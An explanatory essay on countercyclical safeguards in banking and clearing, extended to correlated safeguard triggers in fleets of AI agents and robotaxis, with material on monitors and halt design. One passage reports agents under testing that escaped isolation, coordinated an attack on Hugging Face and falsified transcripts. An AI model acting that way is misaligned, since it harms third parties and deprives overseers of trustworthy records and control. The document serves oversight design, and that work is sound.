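A regulator can keep a risk limit but change how it works in a crisis. Crockett's main proposal was to build up defences in good times and draw on them in bad times. By contrast, a limit based on recent prices loosens in a boom, when measured risk is low, and tightens in a crisis.

The countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III rules that followed the 2008 crisis, moves the threshold in the opposite direction. National authorities can raise capital requirements by up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (riskier assets count for more) in a boom and lower them again in a downturn. Suppose the bank with assets of 100 has to hold 8% in a boom and loses 2. It now has capital of 6 and assets of 98. If the requirement stays at 8%, the bank has to sell 23 of its assets to get down to 75. If the regulator lowers the requirement to 6%, the bank doesn't have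 to sell anything.

Basel III also changes what happens when a bank crosses a threshold. Banks hold a permanent "conservation buffer" of 2.5% above the minimum requirement. A bank that dips into it can keep operating normally, but must retain between 40% and 100% of its profits instead of paying them out as dividends and bonuses.

Another approach is to change how risk is measured. Since the end of 2011, the Basel rules have made banks base their capital for trading partly on "stressed" VaR, which uses prices from a year of heavy losses. If a bank's ordinary VaR triples from 10 to 30 while its stressed VaR stays at 40, the total rises by only 40%, from 50 to 70.

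Clearing houses can use similar methods. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract and collects margin from both in case one of them fails to pay. Rules that the EU adopted in 2013 made clearing houses choose at least one of three ways to limit sudden increases. They can collect 25% extra in calm periods and let it run down, give stressed periods at least 25% of the weight in their calculations, or never charge less than the volatility of the past ten years would imply. Suppose a clearing house's model requires a margin of 4% in calm markets and 10% in a crisis, and ten years of prices imply 6%. For a position of $1 billion:

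| Method | Margin in calm markets | Margin in a crisis | Extra cash to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $40 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| 25% extra, which can run down | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| 25% weight on stressed periods | $55 million | $100 million | $45 million |
| Ten-year floor | $60 million | $100 million | $40 million |

Smaller margin calls in a crisis require higher margins in calm markets. These higher margins also limit how much traders can borrow, which makes the later fall in prices less severe.

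Persaud would go further and let investors with different needs follow different rules. He imagines an investor who correctly picks the ten best currency trades at the start of each year but limits her risk with daily VaR. She loses money almost every year because the limit makes her sell whenever a trade goes badly for a while. A pension fund that doesn't need its money for decades could use a slower measure and buy when banks have to sell. Regulators could help by approving several risk systems, since managers find it hard to explain to trustees why they use one that nobody else does.

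### What happened in March 2020

One trigger that supervisors relaxed at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic was the penalty for breaching a VaR model. Under the Basel rules, a bank's capital requirement for trading was a multiple of its VaR, usually at least three. If its losses exceeded its daily VaR on more than four of the past 250 trading days, the multiple rose, reaching four after ten breaches. Daily VaR was the loss that the bank's model estimated would be exceeded on 1% of days, so a good model should have two or three breaches in that time. In March 2020 a bank with an ordinary model could have many more within weeks. These breaches could raise its capital requirement by a third, on top of the increase caused by the higher VaR.

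On 30 March the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the effect of new breaches by reducing another capital charge. The European Central Bank lowered part of the multiple on 16 April. In June the EU let supervisors ignore breaches that were not the fault of the bank's model.

This relief probably made it easier for banks to keep trading, but it didn't end the panic. The Federal Reserve had promised unlimited purchases of government bonds on 23 March, a week before the British relief, and markets had already begun to recover.

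Authorities also released countercyclical buffers. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero on 11 March and estimated that this would give banks the capacity to lend up to £190 billion to businesses. The United States had kept its buffer at zero, so it had nothing to release.

Banks were reluctant to use the buffers that remained. Federal Reserve economists Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2021) found that US banks that entered the pandemic with capital close to their buffers cut loan commitments to small and medium-sized companies by 1.4% more per quarter than banks with plenty to spare. They were also 4% more likely to end an existing lending relationship. Couaillier and colleagues found a similar pattern in the euro area in *Caution: do not cross!* (2022), a study for the European Central Bank. Companies couldn't fully replace the lost credit at other banks, and some employed fewer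 people as a result.

This is good evidence that banks treated the top of the buffer as a threshold to stay above, even though the rules let them cross it. They may have feared limits on dividends, a bad reaction from investors, or an order to rebuild the buffer quickly. Lowering a requirement avoids some of these problems because the bank doesn't have to cross a threshold. But governments guaranteed many loans and supported households and companies, so most banks never had the heavy losses that buffers are for. March 2020 is therefore better evidence of banks' reluctance to use buffers than of how well buffers absorb losses.

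### Margin rules since 2020

*Review of margining practices* (2022), by the Basel Committee and two other international bodies, reports that clearing houses' daily margin calls to cover price changes peaked at $140 billion on 9 March 2020. Initial margin, which covers possible future losses, rose by about $300 billion at clearing houses that month. It was much more stable for privately negotiated derivatives, where most firms use a standard model that includes a period of stress and, at that time, changed only once a year.

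That difference supports measuring risk over long periods, but a stable model can become out of date. ISDA, the industry body that maintains the standard model, began updating it twice a year in 2025. The model now responds sooner to new risks, and margins may change more often in a crisis.

In January 2025 the same three international bodies issued ten proposals for clearing houses. Under the proposals, clearing houses would give traders tools to estimate future margin calls, publish measures of how quickly margins respond to market changes, and set clear rules for when staff may override a model. The proposals help firms set aside enough cash, but they don't limit how far margins can rise.

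Regulators have also considered minimum margins on loans secured by bonds. In September 2025 the Bank of England published a discussion paper on loans secured by UK government bonds, because many of these loans had no margin. A minimum would limit borrowing before a crisis like that of 2022, and lenders would have less reason to demand a large margin suddenly. The Bank also discussed wider use of clearing houses, which would introduce margins too. In the United States, the SEC set deadlines in February 2025 for central clearing of many government bond trades (31 December 2026) and of loans secured by those bonds (30 June 2027). Central clearing makes it less likely that one trader's failure will harm the others, but more traders will depend on the same margin model.

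### Who decides when to loosen a limit?

Critics of these tools doubt that authorities can recognise a boom in time. Crockett accepted that authorities can't predict when a boom will end and wanted them to look for growing weaknesses instead, but these are also hard to measure. BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) points out that the usual indicators add up data on individual firms and reveal little about how the firms' weaknesses might interact. Raising requirements in a boom is also unpopular, because lending is profitable and few borrowers are in trouble. Knight's *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (2006) describes political and institutional obstacles as well as analytical ones.

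Some authorities now avoid much of the timing problem by keeping a buffer in ordinary times. The Bank of England aims for 2% when risks are neither high nor low, and its buffer first reached that level in July 2023. Authorities still have to decide when to release it, but a crisis is easier to recognise than a boom. The drawback is that banks hold more capital in years without a crisis.

Relief can also weaken discipline, because a bank that expects supervisors to excuse its VaR breaches in a crisis has less reason to build a good model or keep its positions small. The EU's condition that the model must not be at fault helps only if supervisors can tell, while losses are occurring, whether a bad model or an extraordinary market is causing them. Borio similarly argues that under the microprudential approach, supervisors who see every failure as a blow to their reputation may protect banks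 too much, so that investors stop watching what banks do with their money. Crockett and Borio would let unimportant banks fail and protect depositors through insurance.

A general release of capital also helps banks that are in trouble through their own mistakes. Such a bank may then keep lending to failing customers to avoid admitting its losses. The macroprudential argument doesn't justify sparing it if it is small and its losses don't share a cause with those of other banks, because other banks can buy the assets it sells. But supervisors may not know early in a crisis which losses have a common cause.

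Supervisors can avoid some of this problem by telling banks to raise a set amount of capital instead of meeting a ratio. After the US stress tests of 2009, they told ten of the nineteen largest banks to raise a total of about $75 billion, and a bank couldn't meet that demand just by shrinking. The bank in the earlier example would have to raise 2 in new capital, however much it sold. A weak bank would then have to persuade investors that it was worth saving, and the other banks wouldn't have to absorb its sales. This works best early or with a government ready to invest, because few private investors will put money into a bank during a panic.

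## Do AI agents running one model trigger their safeguards together?

Persaud's worry was that banks would copy one another's risk systems. A company that uses AI agents can go further and run thousands of copies of a single system. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that can also act, for instance by browsing the web or making payments. Each copy may have several protective triggers:

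| Safeguard | What sets it off | What the copies may share |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A request resembles those the model learned to decline | The trained model |
| Input or output classifier | A separate program scores the text going in or out as too risky | The classifier and its threshold |
| Spending or rate limit | The agent has spent too much, or made too many requests in a minute | The company's total allowance |
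| Request for human approval | The next action is risky or the agent is unsure | The staff who answer |
| Automatic halt | Several actions in a row fail | The websites and tools the agents use |

In common-mode triggering, a classifier that wrongly flags a phrase flags it for every agent that reads it, whatever happens to the others. Agents can also stop one another when they share an allowance or a team of reviewers. Each agent's use leaves less for the rest, so one stuck in a loop can stop others that have done nothing unusual.

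### A thousand agents and a 1% error

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly stopped in any hour. If the errors are independent, about 10 agents stop each hour and rarely more than 20, which the company can easily work around.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents read the same new document every hour, that one document in a hundred wrongly sets off the safeguard, and that all the agents react the same way. The average is still 10 stops an hour, but all 1,000 agents stop in one hour out of 100 and none stop in the other 99.

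Most real fleets would fall somewhere in between. The correlation between two agents' stops, *ρ*, is zero if one agent's stop reveals nothing about the other's, and one if they always stop together. With *N* agents that each stop with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number stopped is

√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*))

For 1,000 agents and a 1% chance, this gives:

| Correlation between agents | Average number stopped | Standard deviation |
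|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 83 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 triples the spread, and it would be very hard to detect by comparing two agents. Testing a single agent would not show the difference, because its error rate is 1% in every row.

The correlation between real agents is below one because they work on different tasks, and so read mostly different text. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so one copy may refuse a request that another accepts. Stopping together can be the right result, for example when the shared document contains hidden instructions meant to hijack all 1,000 agents.

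### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

The clearest case of such a safeguard failing across a fleet involves driverless taxis, which run driving software rather than a chatbot's language model. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

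Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The company added these checks when it had few cars on the road. The checks had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published a few days after the blackout.

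Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline of the outage. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, so the assistants took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Waymo doesn't explain why the requests surged five hours into the outage.

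The requests look like common-mode triggering. If half the cars had sent no requests, the other half would still have met dark signals and requested help. But the delays spread from car to car, because each request lengthened the queue for those behind it. Some robotaxis also blocked others, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in images from that day. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

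Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or how many the assistants could handle, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the cars send 50 requests a minute and the assistants answer 20. The backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. If requests then drop to 10 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour. At 19 requests a minute, the same staff would have roughly kept up, so a company might see few signs of trouble until shortly before the queue grows rapidly.

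In a real fleet the backlog would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose the 50 requests a minute come from 1,000 cars that each ask once in every 20 minutes of driving. The backlog then levels off with 600 cars stopped and waiting, because the 400 still moving send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer.

The disruption caused by the queue is harder to measure. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, using the regulator's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 cars had to be retrieved. But the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, and Waymo didn't count stops at dark signals separately. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the safeguard delayed only a minority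 of crossings.

Failed phone networks might have contributed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular service, which the cars may have needed to reach the assistants. Waymo mentions only the number of requests. Its account is fairly credible because the company was admitting that its own precaution had overwhelmed its staff, but nobody outside Waymo has published the request records that would confirm it.

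Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems right, because each car worked as designed, and pausing for advice at a dark intersection is a sensible precaution for a single car. The trouble came when many cars needed help from the same few people at once.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer questions. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. But at a hearing in March 2026, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department complained that police and other responders were having to move the cars themselves (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing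 new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo knew of only two such cases on the day of the blackout, but the complaint was about a wider pattern, so both accounts could be accurate.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

Many driverless taxis also stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, but the cause is still unclear. From 8:57 p.m., police received reports that cars from Apollo Go, a robotaxi service run by the technology company Baidu, were stuck in the middle of roads. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 were affected, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. The doors could be opened, but some cars had stopped in heavy traffic, and local media reported that passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours.

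That finding was preliminary, and "system failure" could describe many kinds of fault. Five months later Apollo Go still hadn't disclosed the specific cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return.

Apollo Go's customer service told passengers that the network was at fault, while unnamed people in the industry thought an unexpected event had probably set off a safety self-check, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. A commentary published 100 days after the event, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy", which made them stop where they were. One passenger said his car drove itself to the side of the road after almost two hours. A lost connection that later returned could explain this, but so could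 several other faults.

If the commentary is right, one lost connection in Wuhan set off the same rule in every car in the fleet, which would be a very clear example of common-mode triggering. For now, the stoppage is good evidence that a fleet run from one centre can stop all at once, but weak evidence that a safeguard was responsible.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan and by August had restored it only in outlying districts. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving nationwide a few weeks after the event. According to the commentary, a draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This rule would cover a backlog like Waymo's as well as a lost connection.

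### Do different models make the same mistakes?

For agents built on language models, the best measurements concern mistakes in answering questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public rankings based on multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other 349 models and about 12,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

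In the first ranking, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the wrong answers at random. In the second, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models. In the first ranking, coming from the same company raised agreement by about two percentage points, while a typical increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five.

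People would show some of this agreement too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A few test questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case the study would count accurate models' agreement on the true answer as a shared error. Neither easily explains agreement at two or three times the rate of chance, but both are reasons to expect more agreement than random guessing would produce.

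Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which is closer to a safeguard because the model either lets an applicant through or blocks them. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. However, all the firms were filling the same job, so even perfect screening would have turned some people away everywhere. The simulation shows that different models often block the same people, but it doesn't measure how often those rejections are mistakes.

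### Ten copies that count for 1.4

Copies of one model have more in common than different models do. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, set up small markets in which ten copies of a Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. In a market of people, one trader's mistakes can cancel out another's, so the price is often more accurate than a typical trader. Here the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

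effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten copies count for 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent copies. Adding more barely helps, because the result can't exceed 1 / *ρ*, and even a thousand copies would count for about 1.4. The ten-copy market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time and a single copy did so 70.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The copies could see the market price before they bet, which might have led them to follow one another. Separate runs without a market largely rule this out as the main cause, because the correlation between copies of the same Llama model was still 0.59. Across four model families, the correlation averaged 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. Mixing models therefore raised the effective number of independent agents from 1.4 to about 2.2, still far below ten.

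Much of the correlation seems to come from preference optimization, a stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. Making the copies choose their words more randomly lowered the correlation, but the setting that lowered it most also reduced accuracy. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy.

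The models were mostly small, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more common. The study also has no human comparison group. People also get the same hard questions wrong, so part of the 0.70 comes from the questions and would appear in any group that answered them.

### A floor under the risk

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, take the same idea to a simulated stock market. They split each trader's action into two parts. One is the response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, which pushes the price the right way. The other is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. If these leftover parts are independent, they cancel out as the number of traders grows. If they are correlated, some of the variation stays:

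variance of the average leftover = (1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² / *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance of one trader's leftover part, *N* is the number of traders and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. The first term shrinks as traders join, but the second doesn't depend on *N*, so the sum of the two can't fall below it. The effective number of forecasters is *σ*² divided by this sum.

To measure the floor, the variance that remains however many traders are added, seven language models were given 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. A single model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. By the formula, ten such traders would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and a thousand only to 0.010.

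The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies doesn't address the main source of correlation. Begin and colleagues found that mixing different models helps, compared with running copies of one model. Ross and colleagues compared only different models with one another, so both results can hold if replacing copies with several models helps a good deal and taking those models from separate companies adds little more.

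The link with capability is less certain than its statistics suggest. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect much of the result. Most of the seven were small, inexpensive versions. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per scenario before comparing models, which removed some of the randomness that would make agents differ when each acts on a single answer.

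They then let language models trade a single asset over 100 rounds, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were language models. Acting alike was useful here because the models had good information.

In another version, every model read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Now the price moved further from the true value as more models joined. With only language models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

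This result shows that a shared source of false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but the design made a bad outcome likely. Every trader saw the same comments, with instructions to trade on the lower value. Each market used a single model and had no outside investors who might have bought when the price fell too far. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real markets could weaken or strengthen the effect.

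### From shared mistakes to shared stops

These three studies measured wrong answers, rankings and trades, but none measured safeguards. Putting the correlation of 0.70 into the example with 1,000 agents therefore would not forecast how many would refuse a task together.

Still, there are reasons to expect refusals to be correlated. Developers often teach a model what to decline through preference optimization, the stage at which Begin and colleagues saw errors become more alike. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report supported by the Australian government, lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways a company's agents could fail as a group. In this failure, agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The report presents this as a risk for companies to test for, not as a record of incidents.

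Financial authorities have a similar worry about trading and risk management. Ross and colleagues warn that firms with similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise, citing a December 2025 report from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. That concern covers the models' decisions, and an agent that suddenly stops buying can matter as much as one that sells. In the flash crash of 2010, trading firms' automatic pauses did damage by removing buyers.

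A classifier may be more uniform than the agents it protects. If it involves no randomness, it gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors on identical text are perfectly correlated. The number of agents that stop together then depends on how many read that text at about the same time. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a sentence in a supplier's new terms of service. If 300 of a company's 1,000 agents open that page within an hour, only those 300 stop. If the company puts the same sentence into the standing instructions that all its agents receive, all 1,000 stop.

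## How should automatic safeguards in AI agents be set?

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 purchasing agents on one language model. Each agent places ten orders an hour and checks every price against the same data feed. If a price differs by more than 20% from what the company last paid, the agent halts and asks a person to review the order. On an ordinary day this happens about ten times an hour across all the agents. Five staff review these cases at ten minutes each, so together they can handle 30 an hour.

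At nine one morning the feed's currency conversion breaks, and one price in ten is wildly wrong. Every order has a 10% chance of halting the agent that places it. Only 35% of the agents (0.9¹⁰) get through their ten orders in the first hour, so about 650 halt. This is common-mode triggering, because no agent's halt causes another's. It would become a cascade if the company passed the halted agents' work to the others, which would then place orders faster and meet a wrong price sooner.

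### Stopping the order before the agent

The agent could instead put the doubtful order on hold and carry on with the rest. The company would then delay 1,000 orders an hour but keep its fleet running. An agent would halt completely only if, say, three of its last ten orders were on hold. During the feed failure, this rule would stop about 7% of the agents within their first ten orders. On an ordinary day it would almost never stop any, so a single agent that reaches the limit probably has a fault of its own. Halting the whole fleet is the last resort, in case the smaller safeguards fail.

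The drawback is that some errors don't show up in a single order. If the feed also makes some prices 15% too high, those prices pass the check, and the agents still working keep paying them.

The agent can take milder steps before the hold. It might check the price on the supplier's website, which helps only if the website doesn't use the same feed, or buy a small quantity at the price it last paid. If each agent may risk $200 on a doubtful order and encounters one an hour, the fleet is risking $200,000 an hour, so the company needs a limit for the fleet as well as for each agent.

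In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a form of early halting by training a small language model to monitor groups of AI agents. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or stops it and identifies the step and the agent at fault. It looks for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. It beat much larger commercial models on about 2,300 recorded runs in coding, mathematics and general tasks, plus a separate set of failures. Its error in locating the step was about a third of the best commercial model's.

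This is promising evidence for halting a task early, but the researchers caused many of the failures by inserting errors, and language models labelled other failures. The researchers also judged each run separately. If the purchasing company gave all 1,000 agents a copy of the same auditor, the copies might well make the same mistakes. An auditor can also fail by never halting a run. When Zhang and colleagues tried to train theirs in a single stage, it learned to call every run safe.

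Staggered thresholds do little about the broken currency conversion, because a price that is wrong by a factor of a hundred crosses every threshold at once. They help more when an error grows slowly. If the feed's error grew by one percentage point every ten minutes, agents with a 20% threshold would all start to react after 200 minutes. With thresholds spread evenly from 10% to 30%, the first would react after 100 minutes, followed by about 50 more every ten minutes. The company gets an earlier warning, but the agents with the lowest thresholds raise more false alarms and those with the highest make more bad purchases. A purchasing agent that stops also does nothing to repair the feed, unlike a solar inverter, which reduces the surplus by disconnecting.

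### Recognising a shared cause

A monitor that counts held orders across the fleet would detect this failure quickly, because the broken feed produces 30 in under two minutes. If ten holds an hour is normal and they occur independently, 30 in an hour would happen by chance less than once in a million hours.

The monitor should then check what the orders have in common. If nearly all involve foreign suppliers priced by one feed, the best place to intervene is the feed. The company can stop using it for those suppliers and use yesterday's prices instead, which are slightly less accurate but keep most of the orders moving. Website operators who override their health checks reason similarly, but they can usually assume that a server wrongly kept in service will do little harm, while an agent with access to a company's money may do a great deal.

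A fleet monitor is also a new shared component, and a bug in it could stop all 1,000 agents. Adding monitors helps less if they share a source of error. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, finds that adding monitors can reduce error only to a certain level, the same kind of limit that Ross and colleagues found for traders. If the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%. One of the paper's examples is trading monitors that all use one market feed. Running the monitors at different times shortens the longest gap between checks, but it doesn't remove an error that is present in every check. The purchasing company would do better to give one monitor a different data source, such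 as the company's own bank records.

### Reviewers, safe states and restarts

Reviewing 1,000 held orders an hour one by one would take 167 people. The company can avoid most of this work with a single decision about the feed, then sort the remaining orders by urgency. If 50 an hour can't wait, nine reviewers are enough, which means keeping four extra people trained and on call. Sorting matters as much as staffing. Smith suspects that poor systems for ranking, queuing and assigning requests from driverless cars can cause worse delays than a staff shortage. Bulk decisions could also let a fraudulent order through among hundreds of harmless ones.

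When an agent stops, the work it leaves unfinished can affect agents whose data is good. Suppose the ordering system allows 500 unfinished orders at a time, and an order normally takes a minute, so about 170 are open. If held orders stay open, they fill the spare places in about 20 minutes. By 40 minutes the fleet is ordering at about a sixth of its normal rate. The common-mode event has become a cascade, because each held order takes a place that another agent needs.

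A better safe state would be for the agent to save the order, close it and release the place. The company may then lose its claim on the supplier's stock, so it might keep a few places for essential goods. Smith similarly wants a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stopping state for cars, and questions whether a car that simply pauses in an active traffic lane should be classed as highly automated.

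By noon, when the feed is working again, nearly 3,000 orders are waiting. If the ordering system can take 12,000 an hour and new orders use 10,000, clearing the backlog takes about an hour and a half. The company could restart ten agents first, check their orders, and then let the rest work through the backlog in order of urgency. Some orders will be late.

Restarting an agent also requires checks that restarting a server may not. Staff may have bought urgent items by phone while the agent was stopped, so an agent that simply resumes could buy them again. The agent may also have saved a wrong price as the last one paid, in which case it would reject the correct price the next day.

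### When every agent should stop

These measures keep most of the fleet working. That is the right response to a broken price feed, but it could be disastrous if the agents themselves are the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

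If a safeguard had flagged hundreds of these agents at once, a rule copied from web servers might have treated the flags as a false alarm. Halting the agents one at a time would also have been a poor response, because they shared what they learned and gave one another tasks. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated, so a fleet monitor should use records that the agents can't edit.

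METR investigated the agents' behaviour but didn't test which safeguards would have stopped them. It also left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The incident is strong evidence that many agents can join in the same dangerous behaviour, but not of how quickly a mass halt would have worked.

For the purchasing company, the choice depends on what continuing could cost. Suppose a full halt costs $100,000 in late orders. If the broken feed could cause at most $50,000 in overpayments, the halt isn't worth it even if the company is certain that the feed is wrong. But suppose 300 agents start paying a bank account that nobody recognises. If someone has hijacked them, the company could lose $10 million. It should halt them all if

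probability of a hijacking > cost of halting / loss from continuing = $100,000 / $10 million = 1%

The monitor might count the same number of alarms in both cases, so the count alone isn't enough to decide whether to stop the fleet. Staff also won't have time to estimate these costs during an attack, so they need to agree beforehand which kinds of alarm justify a full halt.

The company can also block payments for the whole fleet while the agents continue to compare prices and draft orders. This protects the money and costs less than a full halt. If the agents were also leaking data or attacking other companies, the company would have to cut off their network access and their messages to one another as well.

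### Harm that nobody can reverse

Nagaraj and Lee examine both problems mathematically, starting with a failure that hits every agent. In their model, an agent's loss is the sum of its own random errors and its share of a common shock. As the fleet grows, the average loss per agent on the worst days approaches

shock size × probability of a shock / share of days counted as worst + average loss from agents' own errors

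Suppose a feed failure happens on 1% of days and costs $1,000 per agent, and each agent's own errors cost an average of $50 a day. The expected loss is $60 per agent per day. The worst 5% of days include all the feed failures, which occur on a fifth of those days, so the average loss per agent on those days is at least $1,000 / 5 + $50 = $250, however many agents the company runs. Without feed failures, that average would fall towards $50 as the company added agents, because their separate errors would average out.

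The formula is sound, but it follows almost directly from assuming a shock that hits the whole fleet. It doesn't show how often such shocks hit real agents. Nagaraj and Lee also show that running different models might not remove the problem, because agents' losses can still move together if they respond more strongly to one another under stress.

They do find that separating agents limits contagion. If every agent in a fleet can affect every other, splitting the fleet into two isolated groups halves the loop gain, for example from 1.5 to 0.75. That could stop a false message from spreading through the purchasing fleet, though a broken feed would still reach both groups.

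Their most striking result concerns irreversible actions, such as a payment that the company can't recover. The chance of at least one such event is

1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

where Λ is the rate at which these events occur and *T* is the length of time. At a rate of 0.001 a day, the chance over a year is 31%. In the model, no number of monitors and no way of reacting to them changes this figure. The company can lower it only by changing what the agents are able to do, for example by removing their access to payments.

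This result assumes that the irreversible action takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it, and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent. The second assumption means that monitoring and halting can't affect the rate, which is doubtful for many real agents. A hijacked purchasing agent might behave oddly for an hour before its first bad payment, and a monitor that halted it in that hour would prevent the loss. The result is therefore a good argument against relying only on monitors for instant actions, but a weaker one when agents go wrong gradually.

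Nagaraj and Lee explain that a delay before an action becomes final changes the result. They count such a delay as prevention, because the company builds it into the action before the agent starts work. The delay has to be longer than the time needed to detect the problem and react. Their formula for the average detection time is

time between looks × (½ + ln(1 / *α*) / *D*)

where *α* is the tolerated level of false alarms and *D* measures how much each look reveals. If a monitor looks once a minute, *α* is 0.001 and *D* is 0.2, detection takes about 35 minutes. If staff then need ten minutes to react, holding every payment for an hour would usually leave enough time, while a ten-minute hold would not. Most suppliers wouldn't notice an hour's delay, but it would rule out purchases that need instant payment.

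None of these numbers comes from a real fleet. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and call calibration the central open problem. Their simulations check the formulas, and the simulation of irreversible events draws the time of the disaster independently of the safeguards, so the safeguards could not have made a difference. Their example of trading desks gives better support for the practical advice. Desks block oversized orders before they reach the market because nobody can undo a completed trade.

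### What rests on analogy

Recent guidance from governments and developers recommends many of the same measures. It favours graded responses, limits on how far one fault can spread, human approval for irreversible actions, and a stop mechanism that the agent can't tamper with. Agreement among experts is useful, but most of these measures have more of a record in other fields than in fleets of language-model agents:

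| Measure | Evidence from language-model agents | Experience elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a task early | Tests on recorded runs by Zhang and colleagues | Relays that isolate only the faulty line |
| Graded response | In use in some products, but its effect on a fleet is unclear | Solar inverters that reduce output gradually |
| Staggered thresholds | No known fleet test | German solar inverters |
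| Fleet monitor | No known fleet test | Website health checks, Waymo's alert |
| Review capacity for a surge | No known fleet test | Waymo's backlog |
| Safe state chosen for others | No known fleet test | Waymo's stopped cars |
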